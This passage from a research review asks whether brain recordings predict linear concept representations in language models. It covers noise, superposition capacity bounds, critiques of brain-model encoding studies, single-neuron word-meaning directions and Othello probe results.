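Merullo and colleagues could also check earlier stages of training for the OLMo models. Relations that passed the threshold early were already linear at that point, so linearity depended on the number of exposures rather than total training time.

A model can recall a fact without representing it linearly. The larger OLMo model could name a star's constellation 84% of the time given five examples in the prompt, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Each star had appeared with its constellation only about 21 times in the training data, and Merullo and colleagues call it an open question how the model recalls these pairs.

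A matrix that maps subjects to answers is a weaker kind of linearity than a shared direction, and frequency correlates with other things, such as how much other information the text contains about the subject. Even so, the result suggests that the brain evidence applies mainly to concepts that are common in a model's training data. The monkeys in the study of hidden rules had practised extensively with the same four images, so the variables that generalized in their brains are more like a common relation, such as a country's capital, than a rare one, such as a star's constellation. Larger models may need fewer examples, which would make linear relations more common in today's much bigger systems, but three small models are too few to establish that.

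### Could the world explain both?

The differences in learning can also support the inference. If two systems with different learning rules, goals and materials end up with similar codes, the cause is probably something they share, and the obvious candidate is the structure of the world. Colour and shape vary more or less independently in real objects, so either kind of system would benefit from storing them independently if it learns about objects.

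Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, turn this into a mathematical argument that covers brains and artificial networks. In their setup, hidden variables such as "elephant" and "pink" produce an image through a non-linear process, and a network turns the image into activity through another. If the combined map from variables to activity loses no information, and the network's task requires all the variables, then for a broad class of networks that classify objects, the best solution in theory makes the combined map linear. The network in effect undoes the process that produced the image, up to a linear transformation, so adding an elephant always adds the same vector to the activity.

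For example, in a vision transformer, the activity for an elephant plus the activity for a pink ball, minus the activity for a plain ball, came close to the activity for a pink elephant, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. Another test, with ten examples, compared the sum of the activities for two separate things with the activity for a picture of both. The sum matched better than chance in the network's activity but not in the raw pixels, so the additive structure came from the network.

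The conditions are demanding, because a network reaches the best solution only approximately and no task requires every variable. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial to assume a true set of variables behind the data, but they argue that the theory still works if the variables are features that someone extracts from the data. The assumption is harder to picture for language than for images. The variables behind a sentence would include the writer's beliefs, mood and purpose, and it isn't obvious that these form a fixed list.

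The transformers that learned different tasks about the same cities developed several geometries, which is a problem for the simplest version of the reply. A better version would be that the shared cause is a world in which a system has to do many things. Language models also have a more direct link to brains, since they learn from text that people wrote. If a model's concepts match ours, the model may have picked up categories that people had put into words. That would still be a reason to expect some similarity between brains and models, but the match would no longer be independent evidence about the structure of the world.

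The main rival to a shared cause is the shared measurement described in the previous section, in which both fields find linear codes because both use linear tools. The two explanations predict different results in some experiments:

| Experiment | If training and the world are the cause | If the measurement is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the same test to the network before training | Clearly lower score | About the same score |
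| Train on tasks that ignore the variable | Score falls | Score stays high |
| Pick a variable that one system needs and the other doesn't | High in one, low in the other | Similar in both |
| Try non-linear decoders in new contexts as well | They add little | They find variables that the linear ones missed |

Artificial networks have already passed part of this test. With the same measurement, Johnston and Fusi found strong generalization across contexts after ordinary tasks and little after grid tasks, so their method doesn't produce generalization by itself. Ordinary linear decoding would be a weaker test, because in the same study a linear decoder did well on the scrambled input code before the second network had learned anything, as long as it was tested in the region where it was fitted. Reports that a variable is linearly decodable in both brains and language models are therefore weak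 evidence for a shared cause. Finding that the same variables generalize in both, and that the same ones don't, would be much stronger evidence.

The most informative experiment on brains would be the one Johnston and Fusi propose, in which animals learn many tasks that use some variables of a stimulus and not others. When they wrote in 2023, almost no experiments had taught animals more than a couple of distinct tasks. They cite one brain-imaging study, in which people learned two tasks on the same stimuli, as some support for their predictions.

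## Do neural noise and limited capacity favour linear codes in both systems?

Brains and language models also differ in how reliable their parts are. If an experimenter shows a monkey the same image many times, a neuron in its visual cortex may fire three spikes on one showing and seven on the next. Any code the brain uses has to work despite this variation. A weighted sum of neurons' responses can handle it with little computation. This gives brains a reason to favour linear codes, but that reason may not apply to language models.

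### Averaging over many neurons

Suppose a neuron fires 5 spikes on average for a square and 4 for a circle, with a standard deviation of 2 from trial to trial. Guessing "square" whenever the count is above 4.5 is right 60% of the time. If 100 such neurons have independent noise, their average has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the same rule applied to the average is right 99.4% of the time. An average is a weighted sum with equal weights, so one downstream neuron could compute it. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* describes Shadlen and Newsome's proposal that later stages of the brain reduce noise this way, by pooling about 100 neurons with similar responses.

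Real neurons share some of their noise, and averaging can't remove the shared part, though subtraction sometimes can. Suppose another 100 neurons prefer circles, firing 4 spikes for a square and 5 for a circle. If the readout subtracts their average from that of the square-preferring neurons, any fluctuation that raises both groups by the same amount cancels.

| What the readout uses | Correlation between two neurons' noise | Result |
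|---|---|---|
| 100 square-preferring neurons | 0 | 99.4% correct |
| 100 square-preferring neurons | 0.1 | 78% correct |
| Any number of square-preferring neurons | 0.1 | At most 79% correct |
| 100 of each kind, subtracted | 0.1 within each group, 0 between groups | 86% correct |
| 100 of each kind, subtracted | 0 | Wrong once in 5,000 trials |
| 100 of each kind, subtracted | 0.1 between every pair | Wrong once in 10,000 trials |
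| 100 of each kind, subtracted | 0.1 within each group, 0.105 between groups | Wrong once in about 90 million trials |

Correlated noise can therefore be worse or far better than independent noise, depending on its pattern. Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2014), in *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*, found the same thing in a more careful model, in which each neuron fires at most one spike in a short time window. Correlations between the two groups sharply reduced errors, while correlations within a group increased them. With fewer than a hundred neurons and correlations of only 0.01 to 0.03, errors fell by many orders of magnitude compared with independent neurons. Errors fall this much only when the correlations are close to a particular pattern, and the paper suggests experiments to look for that pattern in real populations.

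### Noise that looks like the signal

No readout can remove noise that changes neural activity exactly as a change in the stimulus would. If noise in the eye makes a stripe tilted at 45 degrees produce the same signals as one tilted at 46, every V1 neuron will respond as if the tilt were 46. According to *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, one reason to expect such noise is that cortical neurons receive input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal.

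Linear Fisher information measures how finely a linear decoder can tell nearby stimuli apart. If it equals *I*, the decoder's estimate of the stimulus has a standard deviation of about 1/√*I*. If the information is *I*<sub>0</sub> without the inherited noise, and that noise has variance ε, then the information with the noise is *I*<sub>0</sub>/(1 + ε*I*<sub>0</sub>), which never exceeds 1/ε. For noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of a degree, ε is 0.01, so the estimate's standard deviation can't fall below about a tenth of a degree, however many neurons the decoder reads.

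Neuroscientists disagree about whether V1 reaches such a limit. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports signs of one in recordings of hundreds of V1 neurons in awake mice watching moving stripes. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of roughly 20,000 V1 neurons in each of five mice and found that information kept growing, though more slowly than the number of neurons. In one mouse, four times as many neurons would carry about twice the information. When they simulated populations with no limit, an analysis method from earlier work wrongly showed the information levelling off. Their own conclusion relies on extrapolating from fitted curves, and they accept that V1 can't have more information about the stimulus than the retina supplies.

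This dispute doesn't matter much for linear codes, because inherited noise limits non-linear readouts too. A non-linear readout of a thousand neurons can use about half a million squares and pairwise products of their responses, but as Yang, Walker and colleagues point out, the brain can't have more information than it receives. Both sides find that the code in V1 is redundant. A weighted sum can exploit that redundancy, but the code doesn't have to be linear.

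### Noise rules out fine folding

Averaging also helps non-linear codes, such as the one in grid cells. The codes that noise makes unusable are those that fold a large range of values into a small range of activity. An appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition* gives an example that packs two numbers between 0 and 1, *x* and *y*, into one number:

*t* = (⌊*Zx*⌋ + *y*)/*Z*

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With *Z* = 10, *x* = 0.37 and *y* = 0.52, *t* is 0.352. The first decimal place of *t* shows that *x* is between 0.3 and 0.4, and the remaining digits give *y* exactly. But *y* runs through its whole range ten times as *t* goes from 0 to 1, so multiplying *t* by a fixed weight cannot recover *y*.

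If noise adds 0.01 to *t*, the decoded *y* becomes 0.62, an error ten times the size of the noise. If noise adds 0.05, *t* becomes 0.402, so *x* appears to be at least 0.4 and *y* appears to be 0.02. A neuron whose spike count varies by half its average from trial to trial couldn't use this code.

A language model could use very small differences in activity to carry information, because its activity is the same each time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. Chance enters only afterwards, when the system picks the next token from the model's probabilities. A formula in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this could matter. If each of *n* units ranges from −*R* to *R* and a reader can distinguish values δ apart, the layer has at most (1 + 2*R*/δ)<sup>*n*</sup> distinguishable states. For ten units ranging from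 −1 to 1, that is about 10 million states if δ is 0.5, and about 10<sup>23</sup> if δ is 0.01.

Elhage and colleagues still doubt that models use folding much, for reasons unrelated to noise. A model has to unfold the numbers before it can compute with them, and the steep jumps are probably hard for gradient descent to learn. They estimate that even a code with *Z* = 3 would need about 36 units to fold and unfold.

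### Training with noise makes codes smoother

Researchers can add noise to an artificial network and see whether its code changes. A common method is dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step. If a code has no redundancy, each layer loses that share of the information reaching it. With 10% dropout, 28% would remain after 12 layers, whereas a redundant code could keep 90% through all 12.

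Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, trained image networks with different amounts of dropout and measured how quickly the variance of the activity falls from the strongest pattern to weaker ones. If the variance of the *n*th strongest pattern is proportional to *n*<sup>α</sup>, an α below −1 means the code is smooth, so a small change in the image changes the activity only slightly. More dropout generally lowered α and made random weighted sums of the activity more informative about the image. In the visual cortex of mice and macaques, α is consistently below −1.

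They also measured OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 XL and found α above −1 at every depth. This fits the idea that noise pushes brains towards smoother codes than language models need, but the evidence is weak because it compares responses to images with responses to text, covers one old model, and depends on a curve fitted to only the 10th to 50th patterns. A smooth code also isn't necessarily linear. For example, the loop that head direction traces can be perfectly smooth.

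### Concepts that disturb each other

Superposition causes interference between concepts in language models. If a layer stores more concepts than it has units, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so reading one concept picks up a little of the others. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, positive or negative. With 100 other concepts active at strength 1, the interference in a reading has a standard deviation of about 10/64, or 0.16. That would ruin the folded code above, in which an error of 0.1 is enough to change *x* and an error of 0.05 changes *y* by half its range. Folded codes could therefore be fragile in language models even though the models have no random noise.

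The argument from interference is weaker than the one from neural noise. The input fully determines the interference, so a later layer that can tell which other concepts are active could subtract it. A model could also reserve a few directions for a folded code. Language models have some non-linear codes, such as the ring for days of the week, so interference doesn't rule out non-linear codes in general. But a ring with seven well-separated points can tolerate far more interference than a code with ten folds.

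Interference can even be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and then rebuild a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Because "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, the networks gave them similar directions, so each word helped reconstruct the other. The researchers call this linear superposition when a linear decoder can recover the words.

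In a simpler experiment with 12 related features, a network with fewer than six units arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear network would. With six to ten units, it put them in opposite pairs, which only a non-linear decoder can separate. If a unit is +1 for one feature and −1 for another, a ReLU on the unit recovers the first, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second. Shi and colleagues note that as the features become rarer, the ReLUs recover nearly all the variance in each, while a linear decoder recovers at most half. The code fails when both features are present, because they cancel out and the unit has the same value as when neither is present.

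Prieto and colleagues also found that the usual penalty on large weights favours linear superposition. Filtering out interference with ReLUs requires a total squared weight roughly equal to the number of concepts, while the linear solution requires one roughly equal to the number of units. With 10,000 words and 1,000 units, the linear solution's total is about ten times smaller. The penalty might have the same effect in language models, although the networks in this study were much simpler. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) calls it an open question whether networks filter out interference or use it.

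### How many units does linear reading need?

Storing concepts as directions and reading them linearly are separate requirements, and Garg and colleagues calculate how much more room a layer needs for linear reading. Suppose there are *m* possible concepts, at most *k* of which are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. The layer stores each concept as a direction whichever decoding method is used. The table gives the formulas and their values for a million possible concepts, using natural logarithms and dropping all constants.

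| Type of decoding | Units needed, roughly | 10 active | 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method | *k* ln(*m*/*k*) | 115 | 921 |
| Linear, lower bound | (*k*²/ln *k*) ln(*m*/*k*) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Linear, upper bound | *k*² ln *m* | 1,382 | 138,000 |

The formula for decoding by any method comes from compressed sensing, an older field. The decoder used there searches the sets of concept strengths that would produce the observed activity for the one with the smallest total. This takes far more computation than a weighted sum, and no single unit could do it.

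To prove the upper bound for linear decoding, Garg and colleagues choose directions at random, with enough units that the cosine between any two is below ε/*k*, where ε is the allowed error. Even if the interference from all *k* active concepts has the same sign, it adds up to less than ε. For the lower bound, they show that with too few units, some concept's decoder must respond by more than ε/*k* to at least 2*k* other concepts. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign, so activating those *k* concepts together pushes the error past ε.

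The figures for 100 active concepts have large caveats. The lower bound holds only if the allowed error is above 2.24, which is too large to be useful when strengths are at most 1, so 20,000 is not a proven minimum. With an allowed error of 0.5, the lower bound covers at most 36 active concepts out of a million. At that error, the upper bound's constants give more than 2 million units, which is more than the million needed to give each concept its own unit. The formulas are most reliable for describing how the required number of units grows.

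They also describe the worst case, in which decoding has to work for every possible combination of active concepts. As Shi and colleagues point out, average accuracy can behave differently. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions again, 100 concepts active at strength 1 and a threshold of 0.5, each of the million linear decoders would wrongly detect its concept in about 0.07% of cases, which gives about 700 false positives per token. With about 9,000 units, far fewer than 20,000, there would be only one. For typical combinations, the number of units needed grows in proportion to *k* rather than *k*². A language model probably needs decoding to work only for the combinations that occur in text.

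Many models have several thousand numbers in the residual stream, which could be barely enough for linear decoding or more than enough, depending on how many concepts are active at once. Nobody knows how many are. Adding a threshold or a ReLU to each linear decoder doesn't avoid the *k*² requirement, because neither function ever reverses the order of two totals. Garg and colleagues leave open whether two-layer decoders could do better.

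These bounds give no reason to expect a model short of space to stop storing concepts as directions, because even the scheme in the table that uses the least space stores every concept that way. They suggest that the model might read some concepts non-linearly. A linear probe could then fail on a concept that the model stores as a direction, whereas the usual worry is that a probe will succeed on a concept that the model doesn't store as one.

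### Energy and preferred axes

Spikes use energy, and a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Suppose 100 neurons store 100 concepts, one of which is active at a time. If each concept has its own neuron, which fires at a rate of 1 when the concept is active, the total firing rate is 1. Rotating this code could spread each concept across all 100 neurons, each with activity of +0.1 or −0.1. The distances between patterns would stay the same, so a linear decoder would work equally well. But the neurons would need a baseline rate of 0.1 to avoid negative values, and the total firing rate would be 10.

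Elhage and colleagues give this as a reason why the brain might have preferred axes, meaning that concepts line up with single cells. The argument depends on energy use growing in proportion to the firing rate or more slowly. If energy use grew with the square of the rate, the rotated code would use only twice as much energy.

Saving energy doesn't necessarily favour linear concepts. Suppose a brain stores the four pictures with one neuron each for square, circle, red and blue. Each picture activates two neurons, and the parallelism score for shape is 1. If the brain instead uses one neuron per picture, each picture activates only one neuron. The closest patterns are just as far apart, but the score is 0. So the code without a shape direction uses less energy. But it needs a neuron for every combination, so a brain that saves energy this way may need more neurons.

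The residual stream has no such pressure, because a large number in it takes no more energy to represent than a small one. It also has no preferred axes by design, so an engineer could rotate every activity vector, adjust the matrices that read from and write to the stream, and get the same output from the model. The units inside the feed-forward blocks do have preferred axes, because the non-linear function acts on each unit separately. Findings about single neurons may therefore be relevant to those units, but they give no reason to expect a concept to occupy one number in the residual stream. Parallelism scores don't depend on the choice of axes, because rotation leaves angles unchanged.

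### Which way the differences push

Brains are a biased guide to how easily a linear decoder can read a language model, because neural noise forces brains to avoid finely folded codes. Language models don't have this constraint, so some of their information could be in a form that no brain would use. Interference reduces this difference but probably doesn't eliminate it, since a model can learn to remove interference, while a brain can't remove noise it has inherited.

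However, the need to save energy makes consistent directions less likely in brains. It favours neurons that respond to particular combinations, as many did in the monkeys' hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. Language models don't have this constraint, so they may have more parallel directions than brains, even if a larger share of their information is hard to read linearly. The evidence for either effect comes mostly from theory and small networks, so neither justifies a large adjustment to what the brain recordings suggest. Limited capacity affects both systems and mainly favours non-linear reading when many concepts are active at once, so it gives little reason to expect one system to be more linear than the other.

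## What do linear maps between language models and brain recordings show?

Researchers can also compare brains and language models directly. They give a person and a model the same text and check whether a weighted sum of the model's activity predicts the person's brain activity. It often does, and some neuroscientists conclude that the two represent language similarly. If so, findings about one would be a better guide to the other.

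### How the comparison works

Participants read or listen to a text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. The researchers run the same text through a language model and take its activity vector at one layer, *x*, for each word or sentence. For each voxel or electrode, they fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*x* + *b* is as close as possible to the recorded response. Neuroscientists call this an encoding model. It predicts brain activity, whereas a linear decoder uses brain activity to predict something else.

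A regression with more weights than data points can fit anything, including noise. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers in each activity vector, while one experiment in a widely used fMRI dataset had only 384 sentences. Researchers usually penalize large weights and score the fitted map on text left out of the fit. The score is either the correlation between predicted and recorded responses or the share of the variance that the predictions explain. Because the recordings are noisy, many studies divide the score by an estimate of the most that any model could explain, the "explainable" variance.

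### The case for a shared code

In the most cited study of this kind, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models on three datasets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL predicted the recordings best and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better.

Electrodes on the surface of the cortex track brain activity with much finer timing than fMRI. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* recorded nine epilepsy patients during a 30-minute podcast and compared every layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 with the recordings. It found that the order of the layers corresponds to the order in which the brain's response to a word unfolds. The analysis covered only electrodes whose activity could be predicted from a simpler set of word vectors, so the result may not hold elsewhere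 in the cortex.

*Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026), a review by a group mostly at Princeton University, brings together many such results. In one study of about 100 hours of natural conversation, activity vectors from Whisper, a speech-recognition model, predicted cortical activity far better than phonemes and parts of speech did. In another, a linear map predicted activity in a language area of the frontal lobe for words that the researchers had not used to fit the map.

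Nastase and colleagues argue that brains and language models have converged on the same kind of format, in which patterns across many units encode all the structures of language at once. They add that a good encoding model shows that the language model captures features of the text that brain activity also encodes, but doesn't show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, interpret encoding scores in much the same way and ask for behavioural, causal and biological evidence before anyone makes stronger claims.

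Nastase and colleagues describe information encoded in patterns across many units, which is a weaker property than having linear concepts. Grid cells encode position this way, but no weighted sum of their activity gives the rat's position. Nastase and colleagues do say that relations such as gender correspond to directions, but they support this mainly with work on language models. They also call their own diagram, in which "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram, a gross oversimplification, because context changes where each word lies.

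### What a good linear map can establish

Suppose a language model and the brain both arrange the days of the week in a ring, but the brain's ring is tilted, stretched and spread over different cells. A matrix can make all of these changes, so a linear regression would predict the brain's responses perfectly. Yet neither system would have a single direction for "one day later". A perfect linear map can therefore exist between two systems that share the same non-linear code.

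The two codes don't even have to be alike. The table shows how well a regression can do on the four pictures from the start of this report when the model and the brain each use one of two codes.

| Model's code | Brain's code | Variance explained | Does it predict a picture left out of the fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shape unit and a colour unit | A shape cell and a colour cell | 100% | Yes |
| One unit per picture | One cell per picture | 100% | No |
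| One unit per picture | A shape cell and a colour cell | 100% | No |
| A shape unit and a colour unit | One cell per picture | 67% | No |

In the third row, the regression reproduces the shape cell by adding the model's two square units and subtracting its two circle units. The fit is perfect, although the parallelism score for shape is 1 in the brain and 0 in the model. In the fourth row, the score is 0 in the brain and 1 in the model, and the regression still explains two thirds of the variance.

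If the map is exact and a concept has one direction in the model, it must also have one direction in the brain, unless the brain doesn't encode it. But a concept with one direction in the brain need not have one in the model, as the third row shows. Encoding models therefore support inferences from language models to brains, while the argument from neuroscience requires inferences from brains to language models. Supporting that argument in the same way would require an accurate linear map from brain activity to the model's activity.

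The last column of the table shows why it matters which items the researchers leave out of the fit. When both systems have a shape axis and a colour axis, three pictures are enough to determine the regression. It predicts that the response to the blue circle will be the response to the blue square plus the response to the red circle minus the response to the red square, which is right only if the brain's responses add up in that way. So a map that works for new combinations of familiar things is some evidence that the part of the code it captures is additive in both systems. The result for left-out words is useful for this reason, but a ring would also pass the test. If both systems arranged the days of the week in the same ring, a regression fitted to Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would predict the other four days exactly.

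### How much of the score comes from language?

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They first criticised how the earlier study chose its test data. In the main fMRI dataset, people read short passages one sentence at a time, and the earlier study randomly assigned each sentence to either fitting or testing the linear map. Brain activity drifts slowly, so the recording for a test sentence could resemble the recordings for neighbouring sentences used in fitting, for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

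To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built features with no linguistic content. They gave similar vectors to sentences close together in a passage and perpendicular vectors to sentences from different passages. When sentences were randomly assigned to the training and test sets, these features predicted the recordings better than GPT-2 XL did.

They then left out whole passages and added features one group at a time. The table gives the average share of variance explained in brain regions that respond to language.

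| Features in the regression | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL alone | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| The same, plus one fixed vector per word | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| All of these, plus GPT-2 XL | 3.2% | 4.5% |

All these shares are small because they have not been divided by the explainable variance. But in the second experiment, length, position and fixed word vectors did better than the language model. *Large language models reveal the neural tracking of linguistic context* points out that a language model's vector for a word also contains the word's own properties, such as its identity and frequency. So a good score doesn't show that the brain and the model combine words in the same way.

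Feghhi and colleagues also explain why untrained models had done so well. The first non-linear function shifts an untrained model's average activity above zero, so summing its vectors over a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence. The model also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text. Its activity therefore reflects sentence length and position without any learning, and those two features accounted for nearly everything it predicted.

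The same group extended this work to all three datasets in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). In the passages dataset, position, word rate and fixed word vectors accounted for over 85% of what GPT-2 XL explained. In the other two, position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% and nearly 100%. Adding GPT-2 XL to these simple features significantly improved the prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes. Among models that take context into account, the link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain recordings also disappeared.

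The choice of test data changed which layers best predicted the brain recordings. When Hadidi and colleagues split the passages dataset at random, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL did best. When they held out whole passages, the middle layers did best, which is also where probes and steering usually work best in language models. In the other two datasets, somewhat earlier layers did best, so the match with probes and steering is only suggestive.

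### Replies and stricter controls

Nastase, the review's lead author, had commented on a draft of that reanalysis in *Open reviews* (2025). Nastase accepts the criticism of random assignment but warns against extending it to the whole field. The three datasets had only ten, five and five participants, and two of them used short passages or isolated sentences. Nastase names many studies that held out continuous stretches of text or whole stories for testing, and several that controlled for word rate and the sounds of speech. One, with 100 people in fMRI and 95 in magnetoencephalography (which measures the brain's magnetic fields), found that models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain recordings better.

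Hadidi and colleagues largely agree. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets had assigned test data at random. They also accept that position may be more than a confound, because activity at many electrodes builds up over a sentence as its meaning takes shape. Removing everything that correlates with position could therefore remove some real language processing.

Other results suggest that training on language contributes to the match. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) found that training improved predictions in the same set of brain regions whatever the model's architecture, although untrained models already did well. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, reports that the correlation with fMRI survives when the vectors have fewer dimensions, which counters the worry that a long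 enough vector can match anything. Parra also reports that the correlation is specific to models trained on human language.

In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) used much stricter controls on recordings from electrodes and magnetoencephalography, including shifting the model's activity in time and replacing it with random vectors that change equally smoothly. None of the 146 final comparisons between models and brains passed, although the same method found a match between repeated recordings in one dataset. However, only 35 of the 414 prediction scores were above zero before any controls, so the controls had little prediction to remove. Jia says the result is not a general verdict on language models.

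Even when the match between a language model and the brain is real, it may not result from learning to predict words. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes models that researchers trained to predict brain activity poorly while still performing well at language modelling. These models may have lost the information they shared with the brain, or they may have moved it into a form that a linear regression can't recover. Either way, a model doesn't need representations that map linearly onto fMRI recordings to predict words well.

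### From voxels to single cells

Each fMRI voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so fMRI is better at detecting signals that those neurons share. Suppose a voxel contains 100,000 neurons, and a concept makes each one fire slightly more or slightly less, at random. The voxel's activity would typically change by only about 0.3% as much as if all the neurons fired slightly more. A faster stream of words probably does make many neurons more active at once, so averaging would preserve word rate much better than a finely mixed code for meaning. Averaging could also hide non-linear codes.

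Recordings from single neurons avoid this problem. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* found cells in the left prefrontal cortex that responded selectively to certain word meanings, depending on the context. Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons across the frontal and temporal cortex while people spoke (*Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*). According to NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026), such recordings were enough to predict the grammar, meaning and context of the sentences.

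Franch and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in the human hippocampus while people listened to stories, and compared the responses with language models. They checked whether words with more distant neural responses also had more distant vectors in a model, without fitting a regression. According to their abstract, reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, this was true for BERT, whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding text, but the relationship was reversed for Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector.

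If all the distances matched exactly, the two codes would have the same shape, and every concept would have the same parallelism score in both. A correlation between distances shows only that words with similar vectors in BERT tend to produce similar responses in the hippocampus, which could be true whether or not either system has consistent directions.

In *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* (2025), Katlowitz and colleagues tested the idea that the hippocampal response to a word in context is a weighted sum of the usual responses to that word and to the words around it. According to Nastase's summary in *Open reviews* (2026), they found that earlier words shift the activity for the current word, by an amount that corresponds to a language model's attention weights. This suggests that words combine roughly by addition, but the activity pattern for a single word could still be a non-linear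 mixture of concepts.

Context doesn't always change a neuron's response. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, patients heard two stories about the same person or place, and 97% of the neurons that responded to that person or place did so regardless of the story. If the responses don't depend on the story, a person necessarily has the same direction in both stories. The study is good evidence of a stable code for people and places, but it doesn't show how neurons combine a concept with other things they encode.

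### Directions for word meanings in the brain

The most direct evidence on linear concepts in language comes from Zhu and colleagues, who recorded neurons in the hippocampus, anterior cingulate cortex and orbitofrontal cortex while people listened to podcasts. They tested whether neural activity changes in the same direction from "boy" to "girl" as from "king" to "queen", and did the same for other kinds of analogy, such as singular and plural or opposites. They found consistent directions in all three areas for all fifteen kinds of analogy.

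For pronouns, the order of the changes didn't matter, as one would expect if number and grammatical case each add their own vector. Going from "I" to "we" to "us" should lead to the same place as going from "I" to "me" to "us". Some directions were clearer in certain areas. For example, the one for plural nouns was more robust in the hippocampus than in the other two areas.

Researchers look for this same property in language models, and Zhu and colleagues measured it without using a model to predict brain activity, so their measurement avoids most of the criticisms of encoding models. But a direction can be consistent enough to detect even if its parallelism score is well below 1. Some of the shared direction could also come from other properties that words in the same grammatical category share. For example, most English plurals end in a similar sound, and "we" and "us" usually occupy different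 places in a sentence.

Directions can also depend on whether a person says or hears a word. *Mirror manifolds* recorded hippocampal neurons during conversations and found that the directions encoding spoken and heard words were somewhere between identical and perpendicular. Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* reports that a neuron in a bilingual person responds differently to the same phrase in each language, but the pattern of relationships between meanings stays the same and resembles the one in a multilingual version of BERT. A matrix may relate two such codes even if a decoder fitted to one fails on the other, as with the hippocampal maps for different objects on a screen.

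Zhu and colleagues studied relations between single words. Many of the concepts people hope to find in language models, such as whether a statement is true, apply to whole sentences, and this kind of parallelogram is much harder to construct for sentences.

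## Do direct tests in language models bear out the expectation?

Researchers can test directly how a language model stores a whole-sentence concept such as truth, because they can read and change every number in the model's activity. If the brain recordings are a good guide, linear decoders should recover most of the variables a model needs. Fewer of those variables should have a direction that holds across contexts, and some should have curved or tangled codes. Researchers have tested all three predictions, mostly on open models far smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026.

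### A network that learned a board game

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a transformer on lists of legal moves, without giving it the board. Non-linear probes could still recover the state of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes did badly, so the team concluded that the network stored the board non-linearly.

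Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the experiment described earlier on the same network, but labelled each disc by whose it was ("mine" if it belonged to the player about to move) instead of by colour.

| Probe | Accuracy in the first layer measured | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62% | 75% |
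| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 91% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game was right 62% of the time.

On any occupied square, the disc's colour, its owner and whose turn it is are related in the same way as context, image and action in the monkeys' task, so at most two of the three can each have roughly parallel directions. The network has them for ownership. This suits its task because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour.

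Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used these directions. They added the "mine" or "yours" vector for one square to the residual stream and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10. The original team's more complicated edits, based on the non-linear probe, left an average of 0.12 errors.

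A linear probe can find directions that a network doesn't use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes read the board about as well from the first layer of a one-layer Othello network as from the first layer of deeper ones, but that editing the one-layer network's representation of the board did not change its moves in the right way. A network with four layers and one attention head did use the directions its probes found.

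Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

### How much does the input give away?

In *How High Is 0.6?*, a reanalysis of well-known probes, the independent researcher Garg (2026) compares each probe with a "floor", the score achievable without the computation the probe is supposed to reveal. For Othello, the floor comes from a decoder that is given who placed each disc but ignores all the flips. This decoder is right about black and white 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the linear probe, so that probe gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. For "mine" and "yours", the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, which is 92% of the possible improvement over the floor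 when calculated from unrounded scores.

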